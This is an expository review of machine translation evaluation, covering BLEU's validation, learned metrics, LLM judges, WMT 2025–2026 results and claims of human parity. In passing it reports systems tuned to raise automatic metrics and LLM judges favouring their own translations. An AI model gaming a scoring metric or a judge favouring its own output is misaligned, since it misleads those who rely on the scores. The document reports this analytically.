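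In Google's 2016 paper, extra training raised the combined system's BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale from 0 to 6. The raters saw only 500 sentences, and a gain of 0.81 is small by Kocmi and colleagues' estimates, so the mismatch could have been chance. But the training also rewarded the system for doing well on a metric closely related to BLEU, which could have raised the score without improving the translations. The Google team left this step out when it later tested systems trained on the company's own, much larger data.

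### Questions to ask about a reported score

- How many references were there, and did translators write them in the usual way or paraphrase them?
- What do human translators score on the same texts, against the same references?
- What were the languages, the kind of text and the exact version of the test set?
- Which program calculated the score, and with what settings? A SacreBLEU settings line answers most of this.
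- Could the system have seen the test texts or their references during training?
- Did the developers train the system to raise BLEU or a similar score?
- If the claim is that one system beats another, did both take the same test, is one a modified version of the other, and is the gap more than about 2 points?

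## Checking BLEU and its successors against human judges

The BLEU formula does not guarantee that a higher score means a better translation. Researchers have to validate the metric through experiments, by having people rate translations and measuring how closely the scores follow those ratings.

### How validation works

At the system level, each translation system gets two numbers: a BLEU score for a whole test set and the average human rating of its output. The traditional way to compare them is Pearson's correlation coefficient. If system i has metric score xi and human rating yi, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages across systems, then

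r = Σ(xi − x̄)(yi − ȳ) / √(Σ(xi − x̄)² × Σ(yi − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation between metric scores and human scores equals 1 when the plotted scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Agreement is usually much lower for individual segments than for whole systems, because errors on single segments don't average out.

Papineni and colleagues reported system-level correlations of 0.99 with judges who read only English and 0.96 with judges who also knew Chinese. Each correlation is based on only five data points, three for the commercial systems and two for the human translators, who scored at least 10 BLEU points higher than the systems.

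With a gap that wide, almost any metric that separates people from machines will get a high correlation. Suppose judges rate three machines 1, 2 and 3 and two humans 8 and 10, and a metric gives the machines 3, 2 and 1 and the humans 8 and 10. The metric ranks the machines in reverse order, yet r is 0.94. BLEU did better, since it ranked the three machines as the judges did. But it scored the two human translators 6.4 points apart when the bilingual judges rated them about equally, and its correlation with those judges was still 0.96.

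Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that outliers cause the same problem in WMT data. A few systems that are much worse than the rest can produce a high correlation even if the metric ranks the good systems poorly, and the good systems are the ones people want to compare.

Counting correctly ordered pairs makes such failures easier to see. In the invented example, the metric orders only 7 of the 10 pairs correctly. WMT used this measure, pairwise accuracy, from 2021 to 2023. It then switched to soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how certain each comparison is. If a significance test of whether one system beats another gives a p-value of 0.05 on the human ratings and 0.40 on the metric's scores, the metric scores 1 − |0.05 − 0.40| = 0.65 for that pair. A metric that does not distinguish the two systems scores near 0.5.

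### Where BLEU and the judges disagree

Anyone can cut a translation wherever a pair of neighbouring words matches no reference and rearrange the pieces without losing a match, as with the garbled committee sentence. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated that if a sentence has k words and b of its two-word sequences match, there are at least (k − b)! such arrangements. One 18-word machine translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami had 10 matching pairs, which gives 8! = 40,320 arrangements, most of them nonsense. For some longer sentences the number was above 10^73.

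This proves that translations of very different quality can get the same score. It doesn't show how often that happens, because real systems don't shuffle their output at random. Callison-Burch and colleagues offer two counterexamples to address that question.

In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic to English systems, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had produced it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result, without using the Arabic. In one sentence, this entry had "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott", and the phrase earned no credit. Another system's translation of the sentence had about as many matching n-grams but left out the boycott. The judges gave that translation 2s and 3s out of 5, and the edited version 4s and 5s.

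With the edited entry included, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in adequacy ratings across the seven entries (R² = 0.14). Without that entry, it accounted for 87%. An outlier can hide a strong relationship as well as create a false one. The other six entries were phrase-based systems trained on the same parallel corpus, and their developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU.

In the other counterexample, the team compared Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, with two phrase-based systems. They trained one phrase-based system on only 1/64 of the available data, so that its BLEU score was slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges then rated translations of 300 French sentences and gave Systran far better ratings than its BLEU score suggested. Shterionov and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2017, when the neural systems they tested scored lower than phrase-based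 systems on BLEU but did better with human evaluators.

In all three cases BLEU underrated a system that differed in kind from the others. It can also overrate translations that follow the source too literally, because human references often do the same. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell also found that scores against their paraphrased references agreed more closely with human ratings than scores against ordinary references did, for BLEU and for every newer metric they tried. Adding more ordinary references did not improve BLEU's agreement with human ratings on high-quality output.

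Reviews of many studies are stronger evidence than individual cases, which can be unrepresentative. Ehud Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) collected 284 correlations from 34 papers. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for its original purpose, diagnosing machine translation systems during development. He found that the evidence does not support using it to judge individual texts, test scientific hypotheses, or evaluate programs that do something other than translate.

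In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) compared automatic metrics with 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 translation systems. The system that people preferred had the higher BLEU score in 74.6% of pairs. It had the higher score from COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, in 83.4%. They argued that relying on BLEU alone had slowed the development of better models and led to bad decisions about which ones to release.

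Researchers kept relying on BLEU anyway. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 machine translation papers published from 2010 to 2020. Nearly 99% reported BLEU, and about 74% used no other automatic metric, although researchers had proposed at least 108 metrics they said were better. In 2022, WMT's report on its yearly test of metrics, whose subtitle began "Stop Using BLEU", again found that overlap metrics such as BLEU and chrF agreed poorly with expert ratings.

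### What BLEU is still good for

BLEU takes seconds to calculate on an ordinary computer and needs no training data. Anyone can see where a score came from by listing the n-grams that matched. The same output and settings always give the same score, which is not true of every newer metric. *Hy-MT3* (2026), for example, introduces a language-model judge called TransRubric and checks its stability by scoring each translation ten times and calculating the spread.

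Callison-Burch and colleagues criticized BLEU but recommended it for tracking broad changes to a single system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways. The later study of score differences in *Navigating the Metrics Maze* supports this advice.

Callison-Burch and colleagues advised against using BLEU to look for improvements that affect few sentences or that concern something BLEU measures badly. Earlier researchers had tried to help systems choose the right sense of ambiguous words and had found no gain in BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested re-evaluating such work with human judges. A system might get better at working out meaning without its BLEU score rising.

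A cheap metric can also be useful without being accurate, if researchers combine it with some human ratings. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, describe a way to do this. People rate two systems on a small set of segments, and the metric scores both systems on those segments and on many more. The estimated difference in quality is

λ × (average metric difference on the unrated segments) + average of (human difference − λ × metric difference) on the rated segments

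Here λ is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Any bias in the metric enters the two parts with opposite signs and cancels on average. When unrated segments greatly outnumber rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and metric differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the ratings, and one of 0.3 saves about 9%. A metric that tends to disagree with people also helps, because its disagreement is predictable.

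### Metrics trained on human ratings

COMET-22, a widely used version of COMET, is built on XLM-RoBERTa, a network trained on text in about 100 languages. It converts the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, and further layers combine these into a score. Its developers trained it to predict the ratings people had given past translations, mostly for WMT between 2017 and 2019. Words with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, so a translation can get credit for "pass" where the reference has "approve".

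MetricX-25 works on the same principle but starts from a much larger language model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It was trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023, first on single-score ratings and then with MQM scores added. Other metrics, such as the quality estimation model COMETKiwi, use only the source and the translation, without a reference. BERTScore and YiSi-1 fall between the old metrics and the new. They match words by the similarity of the numbers a language network assigns them, but they are not trained on ratings.

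An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the source text, the translation and instructions, and returns a score or a list of errors. It needs no training on ratings, though the instructions may include a few graded examples.

Learned metrics can work for languages that had no rated examples in their training data. De Gibert and de Gibert (2026), in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, had one person per direction rank three systems' translations of about 100 sentences. From Spanish to Esperanto, BLEU gave the better of two translations the higher score 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 60% for COMET and 66% for MetricX. From Esperanto to Spanish, the figures were 67%, 71% and 71%. Some of the difference may reflect the annotators' personal taste, since each direction had only one. Esperanto also takes most of its vocabulary from Romance languages,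 which may have made the transfer easier.

LLM judges can come close to experts, but only with careful design. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists mark errors in 600 English to Russian translations. The team's best set-up ran three language models and used another model call to merge their error lists. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the experts' errors it found with the share of its marks that the experts confirmed, was 52.1, compared with 45.5 when one expert was scored against the others. When deciding which of two translations was better overall, the set-up agreed with the experts 69.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 75.3% of the time.

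Changing only the prompt raised GPT-5.2's F1 from 27.0 to 39.3, while adding poorly annotated examples lowered it. LLM-judge scores produced with different prompts may therefore be as hard to compare as BLEU scores calculated with different settings.

### WMT's 2025 and 2026 tests of metrics

The WMT results for 2025 were surprising after the 2022 verdict. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of metrics with human ratings. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The system-level measure is soft pairwise accuracy, and the segment-level measure is the share of translation pairs that the metric ordered as the annotators did, counting ties.

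| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 | Word similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Learned, translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |

BLEU beat both leading learned metrics at the system level and was slightly ahead of them on single segments. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same result, with 76.7% for BLEU and 70.1% for COMET-22. In the 2021 study, BLEU had 74.6% and COMET 83.4%. The two studies used different languages, texts and versions of COMET, but BLEU's accuracy was similar in both, while COMET's was much lower in the later one.

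Part of the reason is that learned metrics overrate systems that use them to choose among candidate translations, as WMT's organisers had warned. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that had optimised their output for metrics, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25 from 0.711 to 0.756, while BLEU hardly changed. COMET then matched BLEU but did not regain its earlier lead.

Lavie and colleagues have no full explanation for the rest. They point to texts chosen for difficulty, paragraph-length segments, fewer segments per language, and a wider range of languages and quality. COMET-22's training ratings came mostly from years when WMT systems translated news sentence by sentence, so the test conditions may have been too different from its training data.

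GPT-4.1 had the best system-level result but a poor segment-level one, 0.489. This would be expected if its errors on single paragraphs were large but affected all systems about equally, so that averaging removed them. The sentinel metric in the last row uses only the translation, without the source or a reference, so it can't detect a fluent sentence that says the wrong thing. It still did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on single segments, and not much worse than COMET. Much of segment-level agreement may therefore reflect how well the text reads.

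Some participants supplied challenge sets to probe the metrics for weaknesses. According to Lavie and colleagues, these sets showed that metrics can give high scores to fluent but irrelevant text, have a systematic gender bias, and match human judgments poorly for languages with little training data.

WMT changed its segment-level measure in 2026. *Hy-MT3* describes the official procedure, which covered eight priority translation directions. The organisers still used soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems. For segments, they correlated differences in score between translations of the same text, so the size of a difference now counts as well as its direction. A metric's segment-level figures for 2025 and 2026 therefore can't be compared.

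### Ancient Greek and a Chinese classic

Two studies from 2026 tested metrics on texts unlike WMT's usual material. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT translate 20 passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Ten came from a theoretical work with two published English translations, and ten came from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. Specialists marked the errors without a reference translation, and the team converted the errors into scores out of 100.

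The specialists gave one of ChatGPT's recipe translations 95.7, but its BLEU score was 9.1, which Google Cloud's guide labels "almost useless". They gave one of Claude's 97.9, and its BLEU score was 13.8. The recipe book's BLEU scores were low partly because it had only one reference translation, written by a member of the team, but a second reference would not have raised 9.1 to a near-perfect score.

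COMET made the opposite error when it gave 73.3 to ChatGPT's version of a passage full of mineral and plant names, close to its average of 76.3 for all the recipe translations. That version contained 13 critical errors, and the specialists gave it 0. Across the two hardest passages, the specialists' scores were 56.7 points lower than for the rest of the book, while COMET's were only 4.8 points lower. COMET's scores would have given a reader little warning that the drug ingredients were wrong.

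The study also shows how much a metric's correlation with human judgments depends on how widely the translations vary in quality. On the recipe book, where translations ranged from excellent to useless, BLEU's correlation with the specialists was 0.42, COMET's was 0.62 and BERTScore's was 0.85. On the theoretical work, where almost every translation was good, the correlations were −0.08, −0.07 and −0.10. All seven metrics in the study failed to tell the good translations apart. The contrast between the two works is large, though the exact values are uncertain because there were only 30 translations of each.

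Wang and Di (2026), in *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, chose 500 short segments from the eighteenth-century Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* containing idioms, customs or objects that are hard to convey in another culture. Eight language models translated the segments into Japanese, and 16 Chinese and Japanese students and professors rated the translations. At the system level, BLEU's rank correlation with the ratings (Kendall's τ) was below 0.1. This means BLEU ranked at most 15 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as the judges, while random guessing would get 14 on average.

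A version of COMET called xCOMET and two LLM judges did better, with values between 0.21 and 0.36. The best ordered about 19 pairs correctly, but with only eight models, this could easily be chance. On individual segments, all the metrics correlated very weakly with the ratings.

### Corrupting the reference

Most metrics depend on references, and references contain mistakes. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found that 19% to 87% of the reference segments in WMT's own MQM annotations from 2022 to 2024 had at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. They then built a test of how metrics perform when the reference is wrong.

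They took 705 English segments with professionally corrected reference translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged each reference in seven ways. Native speakers who compared a sample of clean and damaged versions preferred the clean one 99.8% of the time. They then scored the same machine translation against both versions. A metric fails on a segment if it scores the translation higher against the damaged reference.

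The team used eight metrics. Three were quality estimation models, which do not use a reference and served only as a baseline. The other five use references and include chrF, a metric related to BLEU, but not BLEU itself. The table shows failure rates for three of these five.

| Damage to the reference | chrF | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters reversed or deleted | 0% | 2% | 1% |
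| Parts left in English | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Replaced by a translation into a third language | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| Replaced by a neighbouring segment | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Negation added or removed | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Names swapped for other names | 98% | 27% | 23% |

Nearly any change to a reference removes some matches, so the chrF score falls whether the change is a mistake or a harmless rewording. Its low figures therefore don't mean that it can detect a bad reference. The learned metrics have trouble with a third language because their networks give similar numbers to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. This similarity makes the metrics useful, but it also means that they can accept a Spanish sentence in place of a German reference.

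Swapped names caused by far the most failures. When a name in the reference was changed, as from "Vicente Siso's painting" to "Pablo Picasso's painting", the score often went up even though the translation had not changed. BERTScore failed on 95% of such segments. The learned metrics did worst when the fewest names had changed, with xCOMET failing on 38% of those segments and MetricX on 30%. Real references resemble this group, since 87% of reference segments with a marked name error had only one such error.

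The chrF result needs caution, however, because its scores rose by 43 points on average after a swap. Putting a wrong name in the reference should remove matching characters, and it is hard to see how it could add so many. Two human translations in another part of the study scored only about 60 against each other, so a rise of 43 points from a similar level would make the machine translation almost identical to the damaged reference. The rise was also larger when fewer names had changed. GPT-5.5 made the swaps and may have altered other wording, or the set-up may have differed in some other way. Until the rise is explained, the 98% is weak evidence specifically about names, and the same doubt applies to the learned metrics' figures for this kind of damage.

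Damaged references also changed how the metrics ranked translation systems. The team ranked nine systems, which make 36 pairs. Swapping names in the references reversed the order of up to 8 pairs under chrF and up to 3 under xCOMET and MetricX. Using references in a third language reversed 3 or 4 pairs under xCOMET and MetricX and at most one under chrF.

Kim and colleagues tried to fix the problem by combining MetricX or xCOMET with a quality estimation model. Taking the lower of the two scores reduced xCOMET's failures on the least-changed names from 38% to 21%, but mainly because the combined metric did not use the reference in most segments. They suggest training metrics to check that names in the translation agree with the source. That seems feasible, because when they gave a language model the damaged references while it translated, swapped names hardly affected its output.

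### What agreement with judges would establish

A metric that perfectly matched a group of human judges on every segment could replace them, but it would reproduce their standards and mistakes, and other judges might still disagree with its scores. When Wang and Di's evaluators rated how naturally the published Japanese translation of *Dream of the Red Chamber* read, students gave it 3.70 on average and professors 4.52, so no single score could match both groups' ratings. Interviews showed that the professors valued a style suited to the period, while students preferred text that was easy to follow.

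Human judges also miss errors. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues compared their experts' annotations with those WMT had collected for the same translations, and found that the WMT annotators had marked only 12.3% of the errors the experts marked. A metric that perfectly matched the WMT annotations would therefore miss most of the errors a professional linguist would object to.

Whether a translation passes also depends on how judges count the marked errors. Zainaldin and colleagues passed 63% of the recipe translations on the overall score alone, and 43% when a single critical error was enough to fail a passage. The first rule could suit a reader who wants the gist of Galen's argument, but someone who needs to know which mineral went into a plaster would want the second.

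If a metric agreed with human judges only at the system level, that would show less than agreement on each segment, because an average can hide failures on the few sentences that require inference. Even perfect agreement on every segment would show only that a high score means a good translation. We would still be as uncertain whether the system understood the source as we are when people grade the translations.

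## Comparing systems with human translators

To judge whether a system translates as well as a person, researchers need ratings of both on the same texts. Google collected some for its 2016 neural system. The team took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, and people fluent in both languages compared three translations of each on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). These are the averages:

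| Direction | Phrase-based system | Neural system | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

Human translators scored highest in all six directions, though by only 0.06 points from French to English. Google also reported how much of the distance between its old system and the human translators the new one had covered:

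(neural − phrase-based) / (human − phrase-based)

This comes to 83% for French to English and 60% for Chinese to English. Google described the test material as isolated, simple sentences, so the gap might have been wider on longer or harder texts.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for a system's translations and their scores for human translations of the same text.

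The test set was about 2,000 news sentences from WMT. Bilingual crowdworkers saw one sentence at a time with one translation, which they scored from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system and a professional translation the company had commissioned both averaged about 69, and the difference between them was not significant.

Under this definition, a less precise study is more likely to find parity. Suppose human translations are really 2 points better than a system's, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 2,000 scores for each, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/2000), or about 0.8, so the study will usually detect the gap. With 200 scores each, the standard error is 2.5, and the study will usually miss it. Microsoft's study was fairly large, and its critics focused on other parts of the design.

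### Single sentences or whole documents

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's output and a human translation. When judging the adequacy of single sentences, the translators preferred Microsoft's output 50% of the time and the human translation 41% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When judging the adequacy of whole articles, they preferred the human translation by 52% to 37%, a statistically significant difference. They also preferred the human translation for fluency, by 51% to 32% for sentences and 50% to 22% for articles.

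Some errors are visible only across sentences. In one article, the system gave the same phone feature several names, including "Twitter Move Car" and "WeChat mobile". Someone reading the whole article would notice the inconsistency, but a rater who sees one sentence at a time could not.

WMT has since changed its procedure. In 2025, annotators using ESA saw several segments of a document together, along with the video for speech and screenshots for social media posts.

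### Who does the rating

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had professional translators and non-experts rank Microsoft's output against the human translation. The professionals agreed with each other more often and distinguished more clearly between the human and machine translations.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) made the comparison on a larger scale. Professional translators used MQM to mark errors in ten human and machine translations of the WMT 2020 news texts from English to German, and ten from Chinese to English. From English to German, two ordinary human translations lost about 0.8 and 0.9 points per segment for errors, while the best system lost about 2.0. From Chinese to English, the human translations lost about 3.4 and 3.6, and the best system about 5.0. WMT's own raters, many of them crowdworkers, had placed several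 systems above at least one of the human translations. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowdworkers did.

In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), Antonio Toral used more context and more proficient raters to re-test three claims from WMT 2019 that systems had equalled or beaten human translators. Only the claim of parity from English to German held up. But in the 2021 evaluation of that direction, which used newer systems and professional MQM annotation, the human translators clearly did better.

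Rater expertise still matters with much stronger systems. Popov, Negodin and colleagues studied eight English-to-Russian translations from WMT 2024, one of them human. On the sample they used, WMT's annotators had given the human translation 89.1 out of 100, behind two systems, and seven of the eight translations were statistically tied. The team had 13 professional linguists re-rate the same texts without time pressure. The linguists spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translated segment and found 4.66 errors per segment, compared with 34 seconds and 0.65 errors for WMT's annotators.

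The linguists gave separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The human translation had the highest average of the two, 83.94, just ahead of a system called Dubformer with 83.87. But when the team added up the marked errors by severity, the human translation came third. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have passed human translators in accuracy while still trailing them in fluency. Most of the team works at Yandex, whose own system came fifth on the averaged scores.

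### Where the texts and the human translations come from

About half of the sentences in Microsoft's test came from English news that translators had put into Chinese to build the test set. Translated text is usually simpler than original writing, so it is easier to translate back. Toral, Castilho and colleagues analysed the two halves separately. They found no significant difference between Microsoft's system and the human translator on texts originally written in English, but the human translator was significantly better on texts originally written in Chinese. The Chinese originals are the relevant test for anyone who wants to read Chinese newspapers in English.

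They also found substantial problems in the human translations from Microsoft's test. A system can reach parity with a hurried or inexperienced translator well before it reaches parity with a good one. The quality of the human translations is still an issue at WMT, where different sponsors pay different agencies to translate each language pair.

### How hard the texts are

If the texts are so easy that almost every translation gets a high score, raters have little chance to see a difference. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, instead collected texts that current systems get wrong. Contributors submitted a text with a correct translation and one or more rules for checking translations. An item entered the benchmark only if the human translation passed and no more than two of the (usually ten) systems did.

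One item reads "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. Across the evaluation set, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 40% of items and GPT-5.6 Sol about a third.

The human translations pass nearly every item by design, so the team also had 22 bilingual annotators rate a sample of 317 items. At first, the annotators gave the human translations 81.4 out of 100 and Gemini's 77.0. After reading the rules, they gave them 90.8 and 68.1. They had apparently missed many of the errors before reading the rules, although the rules may also have led them to give one kind of error too much weight. Since the benchmark consists of known failures, it can't show how often systems translate worse than people on ordinary text.

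### WMT25

WMT's 2025 evaluation avoided several of the problems in Microsoft's test. It used whole documents that were hard to translate and had originated in the source language, and most of its annotators were professional translators or other experienced evaluators. Kocmi and colleagues grouped the translations for each language pair according to which differences were significant. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had them. They were alone in that group for five pairs and shared it with two systems for the sixth, English to Korean.

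Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. It was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs when compared only with other machine systems, and for ten when human translations were included. It scored higher than the human translators in nine of the 15 pairs and lower in six. The table gives ESA scores for some of these pairs. Scores are comparable only within a row because each pair had different annotators.

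| Direction | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 70.3 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 3.2 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.2 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 87.1 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 87.2 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 |

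Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small system from Tencent, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human annotators ranked it well behind the leaders in several languages, including Icelandic and Japanese. Its developers trained it to get high scores from a version of xCOMET and from an LLM judge, which probably inflated its automatic ranking. It was still a strong system for its size.

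The human ratings are more trustworthy for some language pairs than for others. The two annotators for English to Ukrainian spent an average of 23 seconds on each segment, and the segments averaged roughly 100 words, so they had about enough time to read the translation once. Gemini led the human translator by 3 points on that pair, but more careful raters might have reversed the result, as the linguists did with the Russian translations from 2024.

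The result for Serbian has better support. A researcher with translation experience rechecked 40 of the documents because the official annotators had missed some nonexistent words and marked some correct passages as errors. Gemini again had a higher score and fewer errors than the human translator. The researcher also marked unusually idiomatic passages. These made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's, compared with nearly 6% for GemTrans, a system from the middle of the ranking.

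Human translations had also been rated below systems the year before, and *REBEAL* notes that they came first in none of the three 2024 campaigns it covers. By 2025, then, annotators were rating the best systems' translations above ordinary professional ones in several major languages. Kocmi and colleagues note that the annotators' preferences in style or vocabulary might partly explain these ratings.

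### WMT26 and newer models

For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate all the submitted systems except obviously broken ones, instead of using automatic scores to choose which ones people would rate. Kanojia and colleagues recomputed the results from the official ratings for 16 language pairs and 44 systems, counting the human translators as systems. Translations that people wrote from scratch ranked first, while machine translations that people had corrected, known as post-edits, ranked eighth or second, depending on how the scores were averaged.

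The method of averaging matters because a spoken document counted as one segment, while a software document could contain up to 37. In the material Kanojia and colleagues analysed, speech made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. Averaging by document gives speech much more weight than averaging by segment, which helps human translators. On the segments used for comparison, from-scratch translations scored 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on documents with video or screenshots.

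Human translators may have done better on speech partly because they had better information. Annotators judged the translations against the video, while many systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. For two language pairs in 2025, the human translators started from transcripts that someone had corrected by watching the video.

The overall WMT26 ranking is only a rough guide, because most language pairs had no human translation and annotators rated different systems on different texts. It does suggest that systems did not permanently overtake human translators in 2025.

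Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge, prompting it to look separately for errors of accuracy, fluency and consistency. It ranked post-edited translations first or second in all six language pairs that had them. Translations from scratch ranked 13.3 on average, and fifteenth in Czech to German. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge may give higher scores to polished text, or lower scores to translations that depart from the structure of the source. People rated the from-scratch translations highly, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

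LLM judges have scored the newest models. *Hy-MT3* reports scores between 87 and 90 on the WMT26 texts for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The two highest scores went to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was one of the two judges, and Qwen3.8-Max, which is from the same family as the other judge. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues found that five of the six LLM judges they tested favoured their own translations. That bias may not explain the result, because a third model from another company also ranked those two systems highest. None of these tests included a human translator, so they can't show whether the newest models have reached human parity.

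### Languages with less data

Low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, gave the most uneven results in 2025. From English to Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.9 and the human translator 92.6. From English to Maasai, Gemini was also significantly ahead of the human translator, but the scores were only 9.8 and 9.6, so its lead does not show that it translated well. Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai translations largely unusable, and many systems wrote Swahili instead.

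Many of the poor scores for Egyptian Arabic also arose because systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of Egyptian. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 3.2 for Egyptian Arabic even though the automatic metrics had ranked it first. Metrics of this kind often don't account for which language the translation should be in. Kanojia and colleagues had the same problem in 2026, when their first selection method chose 54 documents in the wrong language, mostly Russian, among 198 translations into Kazakh.

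Scores from LLM judges suggest that the gap in translation quality between large and small languages is closing fast. In the *Hy-MT3* tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1 for translation between English and 64 lower-resource languages, the same as for translation between English and 31 mostly larger languages. Microsoft's translation service scored 79.4 for the lower-resource group and 89.1 for the other. But it is unclear how reliable the judges are in these lower-resource languages. For translation between Mandarin and five languages spoken in China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1 under one judging method and 71.8 under another.

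The judge in *FACET* gave an even stranger result for Ladin, a small language of northern Italy. It ranked GPT OSS 120B first and the human translator fifteenth, although the model's average rank across all languages was only 18.4. The most likely explanation is that the judge can't assess Ladin reliably. For languages like this, ratings by fluent speakers are the only good evidence, but few people can provide them.

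### What equal ratings support

If careful raters find no difference between a system and a human translator, we can conclude that the system's output was about as good as that translator's, on those texts and by that method of rating. If the result holds for many translators and many kinds of text, it is also some evidence of behavioural understanding, because news and fiction contain sentences that require inference, and raters would give lower scores to a system that regularly got them wrong.

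But an average doesn't show which mistakes each translator made. Suppose a human translator loses 10 points for clumsy style on each of 100 passages. A system translates 90 of the passages perfectly and gets 0 on the other 10 because it reversed their meaning. Both average 90, but only the system got any meanings wrong. Raters may also miss such mistakes, as annotators did with the *Last Translation Benchmark* items before they saw the rules.

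## Testing whether a translation keeps the meaning

Challenge sets, where each item tests one ability, can expose mistakes that an average rating can miss. Passing an item is weaker evidence of understanding if the system could have translated it correctly without working out the situation the text describes.

### Winograd's pronoun

*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Terry Winograd's 1970 doctoral thesis, describes a program that answers questions and carries out commands in ordinary English. One of its examples became the model for a family of tests. In the example, city councilmen refuse a group of women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". "They" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the women. English uses the same pronoun for both groups, but French uses *ils* for men and *elles* for women, so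 a translator into French has to decide who is meant.

Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, points out that Winograd later changed "the women" to "the demonstrators", which made the two readings clearer but lost the point about French. Researchers now call such a pair a Winograd schema. The two sentences differ by a word or a short phrase, and grammar allows the pronoun to refer to either of two things. Readers reliably pick one, and the changed wording reverses their choice. A simple association between words must not give the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails this condition because pills can't be pregnant.

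Davis gives a general recipe for testing whether a translation keeps the meaning. The tester picks a distinction that the target language requires and the source language leaves out, then writes a sentence in which a reader can infer the missing information. For example, if Fred and George knock on Jane and Susan's door and "they did not answer", "they" means Jane and Susan, so the French is *elles*. If "they did not get an answer", "they" means Fred and George, so the French is *ils*. The ambiguity can also be in the French, since *son* and *ses* can mean either "his" or "her". If a man lifts a girl onto *ses épaules*, the English is "his shoulders", but if he lifts her onto *son lit superposé*, it is "her bunk bed".

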